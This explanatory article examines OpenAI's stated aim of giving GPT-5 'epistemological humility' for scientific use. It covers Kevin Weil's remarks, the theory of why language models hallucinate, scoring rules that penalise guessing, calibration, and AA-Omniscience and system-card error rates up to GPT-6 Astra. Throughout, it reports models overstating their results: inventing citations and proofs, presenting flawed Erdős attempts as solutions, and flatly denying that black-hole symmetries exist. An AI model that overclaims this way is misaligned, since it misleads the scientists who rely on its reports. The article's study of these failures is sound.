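# OpenAI's work on "epistemological humility" in GPT-5 for scientific use

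## What Kevin Weil said, and the ideas needed to understand it

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, began releasing its GPT-5 family of large language models in August 2025. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage plausibly. Its mistakes are hard to spot because its false statements are as fluent and assured as its true ones. This is a bigger problem for researchers than for most users, because they can't check the answer to an unsettled question in a textbook.

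In January 2026 Kevin Weil, who then ran OpenAI's science team, OpenAI for Science, said the company was trying to give GPT-5 "some sort of epistemological humility". Philosophers more often say "epistemic humility", since epistemology is the theory of knowledge and Weil was talking about knowledge itself. He meant, roughly, that the model should present its output to scientists with no more confidence than the output deserves. The phrase is loose enough that it could cover a model that declines to guess, words its claims more carefully, checks its answers before showing them, or reports truthfully on its own work. It could also extend to how OpenAI announces results.

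### The January 2026 interview

The phrase "epistemological humility" comes from an interview with Kevin Weil that Will Douglas Heaven published in MIT Technology Review on 26 January 2026. In his few direct quotes on the subject, Weil used the phrase and said that OpenAI was "spending a bunch of time on" humility. In Heaven's more concrete paraphrase, the model's responses to scientists would change from "Here's the answer" to "Here's something to consider".

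Heaven's contrast describes a change in wording, which a developer could make without improving the model's ability to recognize when it is wrong. In the quoted remarks, Weil does not commit OpenAI to anything that specific.

Weil also called the models "really at the frontier of human abilities", according to The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*, a second account of the interview. His example was GPQA, a test of PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which the older GPT-4 scored 39% and human experts about 70%. As models get stronger, people bring them harder problems, and even strong models often fail on the hardest ones.

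The aim is based on how researchers talk to one another. One example is a former mathematics professor who is wrong 90% of the time when trading ideas with a colleague. Neither person minds, because both know what kind of conversation they are having, and a wrong suggestion may prompt a better one. Weil wants the model to be this kind of partner rather than an oracle that has to be right. A partner still has to be worth listening to, and it helps a great deal if the other person can tell which remarks are guesses.

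This works well for a conversation but less well for research done in bulk. Weil gave figures that show why in *AI for Mathematical and Scientific Discovery* (2026), a public lecture on 4 March for the Institute for Pure & Applied Mathematics in Los Angeles. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand open problems, of which about 700 remained unsolved. Weil said that a model run on all 700 will report that it failed on about 500 and probably solved the other 200. Perhaps 20 or 30 of those solutions are correct.

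That is an error rate of 85 to 90%, about the same as the professor's. Yet Weil described the mathematicians who have to find the 170 or so subtle errors as frustrated. The model presents its attempts as solutions, and an expert needs much longer to refute each one than the minute it takes to dismiss a colleague's bad idea over coffee. Humbler wording would fix the presentation, but it would not save the experts any time unless the model could also indicate which 30 to look at.

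### What Weil said before and afterwards

Weil had been describing the underlying problem for some months. In OpenAI's post *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (20 November 2025), which lists him as author, he wrote that GPT-5 sometimes invents plausible-looking citations, mechanisms or proofs, and that it can follow an unproductive line of reasoning if nobody corrects it. He called the case studies in the accompanying paper curated illustrations, not a systematic sample. He also wrote that OpenAI was working with collaborators to measure and reduce these failures, which is close to the January aim, though the post does not use the term "epistemological humility".

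On the same day, OpenAI released *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead* (2025), a podcast episode in which Weil said that models at the limit of their abilities "tend to still be wrong a lot". He gave the example of a problem with a 5% pass rate, which the model gets right about once in twenty attempts. He guessed that a user might have to ask ten times to have decent odds of a correct answer. That is slightly optimistic, since ten independent attempts give a 40% chance of at least one correct answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and it takes fourteen to exceed 50%. The user then has to work out which of the fourteen answers to believe, when most of them are wrong. Weil thinks most people give up after about three tries because they can't tell a problem the model can occasionally solve from one it can't solve at all.

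His fellow guest, the physicist Alex Lupsasca, had recently discovered some symmetries of black holes. He gave GPT Pro the relevant equation and asked what its symmetries were. After five minutes, the model answered that there were none. Lupsasca then gave it an easier version of the problem, in empty flat space, which it solved. When he asked the hard question again, it produced the correct answer after 18 minutes. Part of the problem with the first reply was that it claimed there were no symmetries, rather than that the model had found none, which would have been true.

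A model can word its replies that way only if something in it tracks how well the attempt went, and there is reason to doubt that this comes easily. Brian Spears, who leads AI work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, spoke with Weil at an OpenAI event in December 2025. *OpenAI Forum Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Breakthroughs* (Nicholson, 2025) reports that Spears found models discuss physics fluently but often cannot tell when they have produced something meaningful until a person corrects them. This is one scientist's experience with the models of 2025, not a measurement, but it suggests that models fail to recognise good results as well as presenting bad ones with too much assurance.

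In the January interview, Weil gave no method for producing humility, apart from a remark about using the model as its own critic. He also gave no way to measure it and no date by which scientists should expect it. The lack of a measure is the most serious gap, because without one nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the work succeeded.

The day after the interview, Weil was on the podcast Latent Space to launch Prism, a writing tool for scientists, and in *Prism* (2026) he suggested that authors use the model to make sure all their references are real. In the March lecture, he named verification first among the things AI still struggles with in research and said that "the model can be overconfident". He explained that a model may rest the key step of a proof on a lemma, and a mathematician then has to find out whether the lemma exists and whether it supports that step.

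Weil applied the same caution to OpenAI's own results. The company had entered First Proof, a set of ten research-level questions whose authors had already solved them and kept the solutions encrypted for a week. OpenAI at first thought its internal model had solved six. One solution turned out to be wrong almost immediately after publication, so Weil told the audience that "we believe" the number is five, and remarked that it is odd to need the word "believe" in mathematics. The write-up also included the attempts that OpenAI was fairly sure were wrong, so that mathematicians could see how the model fails.

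The remedy Weil discussed in the lecture was automatic checking rather than a change of tone. He said that OpenAI and other laboratories were looking at translating proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, so that a model might discover by itself that 170 of its 200 solutions do not hold. This is much more specific than anything in the interview, but it applies only to mathematics and anything else people can state as precisely. When an audience member asked how OpenAI trains its models, Weil said that the company does not talk about that much and that he could not say.

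Six days later he recorded *EP 15* (2026) of the podcast Accelerate Science Now, where he described research with a model as a long back-and-forth in which the scientist keeps questioning the answers. He said he could not do anything like the physics that Lupsasca can with the same model. This leaves the scientist to do much of the doubting. a16z speedrun's *OpenAI's Kevin Weil on the Future of Scientific Discovery* summarises a talk to start-up founders in which he recommended combining several models over writing one giant prompt "and hoping the answer is right". He said OpenAI itself combines models in many places. His advice was about building reliable products in general, and he did not say whether OpenAI combined models to make GPT-5 humbler with scientists.

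### OpenAI for Science

Weil came to the subject from product management. He had dropped out of a physics doctorate at Stanford, run product teams at Twitter and Instagram, and joined OpenAI in 2024 as chief product officer. On 2 September 2025 he announced in a thread on X that he was starting OpenAI for Science. Weil (2025) called the goal "the next great scientific instrument" and said he would hire a small team of academics who were at the top of their fields, convinced of AI's promise and good at explaining science. (Heaven's interview puts the launch in October, a month after the thread.)

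In the March podcast, Weil described the group as primarily an AI research team. It employed working mathematicians, physicists and biologists to help make the models better at their subjects, and it also built products such as Prism. So when Weil spoke in January about what OpenAI was trying to do to GPT-5, he was leading a team that helped improve the models themselves.

The team did not last long as a separate unit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported on 17 April that Weil was stepping down, less than three months after the interview appeared. According to Quartz (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the science work was being folded into the model development, product and infrastructure groups. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* reported that the division would be split up among other research teams, and that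 Prism and its staff would move to Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

The reorganisation may not have ended the work on humility. If the aim depends on how OpenAI trains its main models, it makes sense to give the work to the people who train them. But the executive who had stated the aim in public was gone, and so was the team that scientists could have asked about it. The main evidence of what became of the work is now the general models that OpenAI released afterwards and the tests that OpenAI and others ran on them.

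### The models, in order

Those models came quickly, and a figure for one of them says little about the next. The main releases were these:

- August 2025: GPT-5.
- November 2025: GPT-5.1. Weil was praising its Pro version by the 20th.
- December 2025: GPT-5.2, the current version when Weil gave the interview.
- March 2026: GPT-5.4, which Weil mentioned using on the 10th.
- Between March and July 2026: GPT-5.5.
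- July 2026: GPT-5.6, in three sizes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the document of safety and reliability tests that accompanies a release, lists them as Sol, the flagship; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest.
- September 2026: GPT-6 Astra. It went to a limited set of organisations on the 3rd, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
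- By November 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra.

The name "GPT-5" can refer to more than one model. Two days after its release, Willison (2025) quoted the business-school professor Ethan Mollick's complaint that users who ask "GPT-5" a question sometimes get the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. The service switched between models that reason at length before answering and models that hardly reason at all. In one independent ranking, GPT-5 came first at its highest reasoning setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest. A reliability figure for "GPT-5" therefore means little unless the reader knows which setting was used.

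### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), published four months before the interview, describes a widely used chatbot that confidently gave three different titles when asked for the title of a researcher's doctoral dissertation, all of them wrong.

The alternative is abstention, where the model answers "I don't know" instead of guessing. OpenAI described abstaining in that article as part of humility, which it lists among its core values. The company had therefore already used the word to mean declining to answer when unsure, before Heaven's paraphrase used it to mean answering more tentatively. A scientist may well want tentative answers, since a guess from a model with broad knowledge can be useful, and a model that abstained on every open problem would be no use in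 frontier research.

Abstaining can greatly reduce a model's errors while barely changing its accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly. OpenAI compared two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy, the usual measure, but when the newer model answered, it was right about 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the older one.

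Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true, and likewise at every other confidence level. If a model makes 100 claims with 90% confidence each and 70 are true, it is overconfident, with a calibration gap of 20 percentage points.

Accuracy is different from calibration. A model that gets 95 out of 100 claims right but gives each only 60% confidence is very accurate but badly calibrated, because its confidence is 35 points too low. A model that gets only 30 right and gives each claim 30% confidence is wrong most of the time but perfectly calibrated. The same would be true of the mathematics professor if he told his colleague that each idea had about a one in ten chance of being right.

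Real models state different confidences for different claims, and a simple average can then hide the errors. The usual remedy is to sort the claims into groups by stated confidence, take the gap within each group, and average those gaps in proportion to the size of the groups. This gives the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the number of claims, n_b is the number in group b, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a model gives 60 claims 90% confidence and 48 of them are true, and gives another 40 claims 60% confidence and 28 of them are true. Its average confidence is 78% and its overall accuracy is 76%, so it looks well calibrated. But its confidence is 10 points too high for the first group and 10 points too low for the second, so its expected calibration error is 10 points.

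A model could be perfectly calibrated and still not save Weil's mathematicians any time. If it attached a confidence of 15% to each of his 200 claimed solutions, of which 30 are right, the calibration gap would be zero, but the mathematicians would still have 200 proofs to read. Suppose instead that it gave 50 of them a confidence of 50%, with 25 correct, and the other 150 about 3%, with 5 correct. It would be just as well calibrated, and a mathematician who read only the 50 would find 25 of the 30 correct solutions. The second set of scores would save time because it separates likely successes from likely failures, which forecasters call resolution.

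OpenAI argued in the hallucination article that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori. A model with some knowledge of the language has the harder task of estimating how likely its answer is to be right. A strong model working on an open research problem is nearly always in the second position, because it has substantial but insufficient knowledge of the subject.

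### Hedging and overclaiming

Hedging is wording that signals uncertainty, such as "possibly" or "something to consider". It is less precise than a percentage, because two readers can take "possibly" to mean quite different odds. It is also informative only if it varies with the chance of error. If a model put "Here's something to consider" in front of all 200 Erdős solutions, it would sound humble but wouldn't help the mathematicians tell which solutions were more likely to be correct.

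Overclaiming means saying more than the evidence supports. A model or a person might announce a proof that has a gap in it, present a solution already in the literature as new, or report a check they never ran. Weil himself deleted posts in October 2025 that overstated what GPT-5 had done in mathematics. An expert or a proof checker can find a gap in a proof, and a literature search can settle whether a result is new, but to find out whether a model ran a check, someone has to look at a record of what it did.

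## Why models guess, and whether OpenAI's models learned to say "I don't know"

Weil did not explain why a model presents a guess as a fact, but OpenAI researchers had published an explanation four months earlier. The paper behind OpenAI's article on hallucination is by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology. They blame two stages of development. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text but still cannot tell some false statements from true ones. In post-training, developers refine the model for use and judge it mostly by tests where a guess can raise the score but never lower it. In April 2026 *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), which adds an experiment on GPT-5.

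### How pretraining produces errors

Kalai and his co-authors prove that a model which fits its training text well will usually produce some false statements, even if every statement in that text is true.

The proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of sorting true from false. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible errors picked at random. A language model can sort the pile, because it assigns a probability to any piece of text. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above a cut-off of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. The theorem relates the two tasks:

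error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the total the training text gives them.

If the model gives a false statement a probability above the cut-off, it has sorted that statement wrongly and will also write it fairly often. If it gives a true statement a probability below the cut-off, it has sorted that one wrongly too. The model still writes low-probability statements about as often as they occur in its training text, but it can't tell the true ones from the far larger number of false ones, so most of the low-probability statements it writes are false.

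This depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining improves the model's fit to the text, and if the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve that fit. A small δ is a weak form of calibration that applies to the probabilities the model gives to text, not to any confidence it states to a user. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after further training.

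Some facts are impossible to sort because they follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. For facts like this, the paper gives a lower bound based on singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of observations seen only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, then roughly 20% of those that come up later will be ones the model has never seen. With at least 99% probability:

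hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

s is the share of singletons and N the number of training examples. For birthdays |E| is 364, since every other date is wrong. With s at 20% and a billion examples, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so a model with δ near zero would hallucinate at least 19% of the time.

Much of science probably consists of facts like these, such as a measurement that appears in one table of one thesis. Invented references, which Weil had admitted were a problem in GPT-5, are harder to explain this way. Kalai and colleagues point out that a publication usually appears in many places, such as the author's web page and other papers' bibliographies, so few should be singletons. They suspect that neural networks store titles less well than databases do. If so, the information was in the training text but the model didn't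 retain it.

The theory also fits some kinds of research better than others. In an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, a fact is anything that the source of the training documents could contain, and there is no separate notion of truth. If that definition is taken literally, a correct new theorem would count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper avoids this by allowing any division of plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Its general theorem therefore covers proofs, and implies that a model that can't tell sound proofs from flawed ones will write flawed ones. But its numerical bound is for arbitrary facts and doesn't estimate how often a model will get a proof wrong.

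Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. Kalai and his co-authors describe a system that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. By their theorem, such a system must imitate its training text poorly. Developers therefore have to move a model away from pure imitation after pretraining, and they have many techniques for doing so.

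### Why tests reward guessing

The second half of the paper explains why those techniques have not solved the problem. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model asked for a birthday it doesn't know has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it guesses and no chance if it abstains. Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice on any question where a guess has some chance of being right, however unsure the model is.

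Kalai and his co-authors found that nine of ten widely used tests give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though a reply that admits ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. One of the nine is GPQA, the test Weil cited in January. Its questions are multiple choice with four options, so a model that guessed at random whenever it could not work out the answer would gain a point on about a quarter of those questions.

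Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so a change that makes a model more honest about its ignorance can look like it made the model worse. The paper compares the model to a student who is always sitting an exam. This argument shows that the scores encourage guessing, but not how much of any model's guessing they cause. A developer who cared enough about hallucination could still accept a lower score.

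The researchers think adding a few tests for hallucination won't fix this, because hundreds of ordinary tests would still reward guessing. They want to change how the main tests are scored.

### The proposed scoring rule

Under the proposed scoring rule, each question comes with a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The instructions to the model include both the threshold and the penalty.

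If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it does better to abstain. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 points from its guess and none from abstaining. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty at this threshold as 2, which is a slip. The Nature version has 3.)

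The American SAT used to penalize wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams have done so too. The paper adds two proposals, which are to state the penalty in the question itself and to apply it in established tests instead of special hallucination tests. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses readily scores better when the penalty is low, and a more cautious model scores better when it is high. Stating the penalty means a single model can do well at every penalty level.

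The rule can also express the difference between Weil's two uses of a model. Of the 200 Erdős solutions in his lecture, perhaps 30 are correct. At t = 0.5, each wrong solution loses a point, so submitting all 200 scores 30 − 170 = −140. At t = 0.1, each wrong solution loses only a ninth of a point, and submitting all 200 scores about +11. The low threshold suits a conversation between colleagues, while the higher one is closer to what a mathematician needs when checking long proofs.

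Kalai and colleagues concede, though, that users rarely state a threshold, so a model would normally have to work out from context how much a mistake matters. They also admit that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is crude. It leaves out replies such as "I would guess…", which are close to what Weil wanted.

### GPT-5 under stated penalties

The Nature paper tests the idea on GPT-5 and on leading models from Google, xAI and Anthropic, using the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. The researchers first asked the questions without mentioning any penalty. They then added a simple safeguard in which each model answered every question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed.

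Without the safeguard, GPT-5 answered 49% of the questions correctly. Its score was 0.05 per question with one point subtracted for each error, so it answered about 44% wrongly. With the safeguard, it answered 42% correctly and about 14% wrongly. The safeguard therefore reduced correct answers by 7 percentage points and errors by about 30. Most scientists would prefer the second result, but the safeguard would have lowered GPT-5's score on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

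The researchers then stated the scoring in the question. When they told GPT-5 that abstaining earned half a point, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, its score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18. With the safeguard it reached 0.30. When the scoring was stated, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero, where the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

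GPT-5 could therefore become more cautious on request, but not cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. The test shows that GPT-5 remained strongly overconfident even when its instructions stated the penalty for an error. It is not a ranking of the four models, because it used default settings and one simple safeguard.

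### Uses of the rule since then

Other researchers have trained models on the rule directly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026) describes an earlier attempt that picked thresholds at random during training and rewarded the model according to the formula. The size of the reward did little to help the model tell thresholds apart. The new method varies the thresholds on a schedule, and a single model learned to behave differently at different thresholds. The paper's authors believe this is the first success of its kind.

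A second paper from the same month, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), uses a rescaled version of this rule. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15, a wrong one loses 0.85 and abstaining earns nothing. The paper notes that the rule gives the model a reason to abstain when unsure but doesn't ensure that it knows its own chance of being right. For example, a model that can't tell which of its 200 proofs are sound can only submit all of them or none.

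OpenAI reported error rates rather than using the rule in the hallucination sections of the system cards it published for its main models between April and September 2026. It is unknown whether OpenAI used a similar rule in training.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, came closest to adopting the OpenAI paper's proposal. In November 2025 it released AA-Omniscience, a test that deducts a point for each wrong answer, and cited the paper as a reason for the penalty. By April 2026 the test was one of the ten components of the company's Intelligence Index, its overall ranking score. This is close to what Kalai and his co-authors had asked for, because guessing too much now lowers a model's score in a prominent ranking.

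### What AA-Omniscience measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources and removes those that are ambiguous or too easy. The model has no search engine or other tools. Its instructions tell it that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

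A second model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain without checking a reliable source counts as an abstention.

The company calculates two main figures from the grades, besides plain accuracy:

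Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + abstained)

The index runs from −100 to 100 and matches the OpenAI rule at a threshold of 0.5, although the instructions, as Jackson and colleagues describe them, don't specify an exact threshold. A model that abstained on everything would score 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models in the first round, because only three scored above zero.

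The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the model's responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5, at its "high" reasoning setting, got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore answered about 49% of all questions wrongly (81% of the remaining 61%), despite instructions to abstain when unsure. xAI's Grok 4 had the same accuracy but a hallucination rate of 64%, so a model can match GPT-5's accuracy while guessing less.

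GPT-5.1 did better. Jackson and colleagues place it among the models that combine strong knowledge with relatively good reliability. The improvement did not last into 2026. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard that April, GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" effort had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but an index of only 20. The index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, which for GPT-5.5 was 37/43, or 86%.

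The 86% is how often GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer when it did not have the right one. The share of all its answers that were false was much lower. It gave about 37 wrong answers for every 57 correct ones, so about 39% of the answers graded as plainly right or wrong were wrong.

The hallucination rate can also rise while a model becomes more reliable overall. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from about 49% to 37%, while the hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly, which left fewer on which it could guess, but it guessed on a larger share of those. The share of wrong answers is more useful for estimating how often the model will mislead a user. But the hallucination rate is the better guide to whether OpenAI's models had learned to abstain, and by that measure they had got slightly worse.

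Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 9 September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy also rose by 4 points, so the rate did not fall simply because the model abstained more often across the board, which would have lost some correct answers along with the wrong ones.

The accuracy figures behind that comparison can be estimated from Astra's index on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, which in September was 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh. If its index at maximum effort was also about 43, a hallucination rate of 51% implies that it answered about 62% of questions correctly and 19% incorrectly. Sol, whose accuracy was 4 points lower, would have answered about 58% correctly and 38% incorrectly.

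| Model and effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share of all questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | about 58% (estimate) | 92% | about 38% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | about 62% (estimate) | 51% | about 19% (estimate) |

The comparison between Sol and Astra is the most reliable in the table, because Artificial Analysis ran both at the same effort setting and reported them together. The earlier models ran at lower settings, which may account for part of the difference between them and Sol. The settings probably don't explain much of the difference in accuracy, since GPT-5.5 scored 56% at high effort and 57% at xhigh. None of the four was the current model when Weil gave his interview, so the table can't show where GPT-5.2 stood then.

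On these estimates, Astra gave about half as many wrong answers as Sol. It gave a partial answer or abstained on nearly a fifth of the questions, compared with about 3% for Sol. It still gave a wrong answer on half the questions it could not answer correctly, even though it was told to answer only if confident.

OpenAI has not explained the change. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes improvements to the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. These range from the mix of pretraining data to how OpenAI grades the model during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers. The 2025 paper would recommend a change in grading, but OpenAI does not say that the new grading rewards abstention. It also does not connect the change to Weil's aim for scientists.

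OpenAI had earlier reported in *Introducing SimpleQA* that its o1 models, which reason before they answer, declined to answer more often than its GPT-4o models did, and suggested that reasoning might help a model recognise when it doesn't know. But the later o4-mini, which also reasons, almost never abstained on the same test. Sol's 92% came at its maximum reasoning effort, so more reasoning evidently doesn't produce abstention by itself.

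### OpenAI's own factuality tests

OpenAI's own tests are closer to ordinary use because they measure the number of factual errors in whole replies to realistic requests. They suggest steady progress through the spring and summer of 2026, while the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was above 85%.

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. It found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct", yet its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The reason was that GPT-5.5 made more claims per response. (The 23% probably refers to a fall in the share of false claims. If more than 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were already correct, the share of correct ones could not rise by 23%.)

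A model that makes a smaller share of false claims can still produce almost as many responses with errors if it makes more claims per response. As a hypothetical example, suppose the older model makes 20 claims per response, 5% of them are false, and errors are independent. Then 64% of its responses contain at least one error. If the newer model cuts the false share by 23%, to 3.85%, but makes 25 claims per response, 62.5% of its responses contain at least one error, a relative drop of less than 3%.

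The figure that matters to a scientist depends on the task. For a list of possible experiments, the reliability of each suggestion matters, and a longer list of better suggestions is an improvement. In a proof or a chain of calculations, one false step can ruin the result, so the relevant figure is the one for whole responses, which barely changed. A humbler model could have improved that figure by leaving out the claims it was least confident in.

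OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 on a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and found signs that it fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. The company suspected that its process for removing personal details was causing false alarms and said it would investigate.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers the fast model that most ChatGPT users had from May, added two sets of prompts. One set resembled ordinary requests that involve many facts, and the other consisted of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access checked the claims. GPT-5.5 Instant improved significantly on its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on all the sets, with the largest improvement on the medical, legal and financial questions.

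Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, reported that the new ChatGPT version of GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut them by over 60% on the high-stakes set and by roughly 30% on the other two.

In OpenAI's test, Sol made 60% fewer errors than a weaker, faster model. In Artificial Analysis's test, which used questions chosen to be hard for the best models, Sol guessed on 92% of the questions it couldn't answer. These results are compatible because a model can make fewer errors simply by knowing more, as Sol may well have done, without becoming any more willing to admit ignorance.

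Astra is the first model in this series to improve clearly on both kinds of test. OpenAI found that it made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol in conversations users had flagged, and was significantly less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. These gains were largest when Astra spent very little time reasoning, whereas the improvement Artificial Analysis found was at maximum reasoning effort.

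These flagged conversations probably make newer models look somewhat better than they are, because they were chosen for mistakes an older model made. A new model that made just as many mistakes, but in different places, could score better on them. OpenAI warns that the sets are deliberately difficult and do not show how often its models err in ordinary use. Its error rates also don't measure usefulness, so a model that declined every request would get a perfect score. AA-Omniscience avoids that problem by reporting accuracy alongside the hallucination rate.

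### From factual questions to research

Scientists depend on a model's memory for facts, and a model that guesses at the heating value of coal coke may also guess at a lemma, so the fall from 92% to 51% is relevant to research. But both figures are averages over six fields, including law and business, and they come from questions that already have a short, agreed answer.

Research questions often don't have an answer key. Nobody could have graded the Erdős solutions against one, and a model's ability to tell whether it remembers a date may not help it much in judging whether step 14 of a new proof holds. Tests of recall also don't include cases like Lupsasca's first exchange with GPT Pro, in which the model failed to find an answer and replied with a definite no.

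Scientists also usually let the model search the web, which AA-Omniscience forbids. Search should help with published facts. But Kalai and his co-authors point out that accuracy scoring still rewards a guess whenever search fails to settle the question, as it always will on an open problem.

The largest gap is that AA-Omniscience does not measure whether a model offers ideas tentatively, as Weil wanted. It counts a reply as an abstention only if the reply contains no answer. If a model replied that the heating value of coal coke might be 28.0 but that the user should check, the grader would mark it wrong, just as if the model had stated the number with certainty.

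## Changing how confident an answer sounds

The only change by OpenAI that Heaven's interview describes is to the wording of answers. AA-Omniscience does not score tentative answers differently, but a scientist might take the wording into account. The Decoder said it remained to be seen whether the change would go beyond rhetoric. That depends on whether the model uses tentative wording where it is more likely to be wrong.

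### Internal scores, stated numbers and wording

A model's confidence in an answer can mean the probability implied by its internal scores, the number it gives when a user asks how sure it is, or how certain its wording sounds, and these can all differ.

The internal scores are the probabilities the model gives to each possible next piece of text. If a question has four options and the model gives B a probability of 0.55, that is a usable estimate of how likely B is to be right. OpenAI used scores of this kind in 2023 when it found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before its later training. The scores are harder to use for longer answers because there may be many ways to phrase one correct result, so the probability of any particular sentence can be tiny even when the result is almost certain. A researcher can get around this by asking the same question many times and counting how often the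 answers agree, but they will also agree if the model makes the same mistake every time.

When a user asks for a percentage, the model generates the number as it generates any other text, so the number need not match the model's internal scores. A model could therefore give option B an internal probability of 0.55, write "The answer is B", and claim to be 90% sure when asked. If OpenAI then trained it to write "You might consider B", both numbers could stay the same.

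OpenAI's reasoning models also work through a problem in a hidden chain of thought before they reply. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public guidelines for how its models should behave, users see at most a summary of this reasoning, so a scientist may never see a doubt that appears in the reasoning.

### Why the same hedge on everything doesn't help

Suppose a model gives a chemist ten claims about a catalyst, five of which are true, and labels every one "something to consider". If she has time to test five, she will pick at random and find two or three true ones on average, just as she would have without the labels.

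Now suppose the model sorts the same ten claims into five "likely" ones, of which four are true, and five "unlikely" ones, of which one is true. If she tests the likely ones, she finds four true claims. The model is no better at chemistry, and half of its claims are still false, but she can now use its wording to decide which claims to test first.

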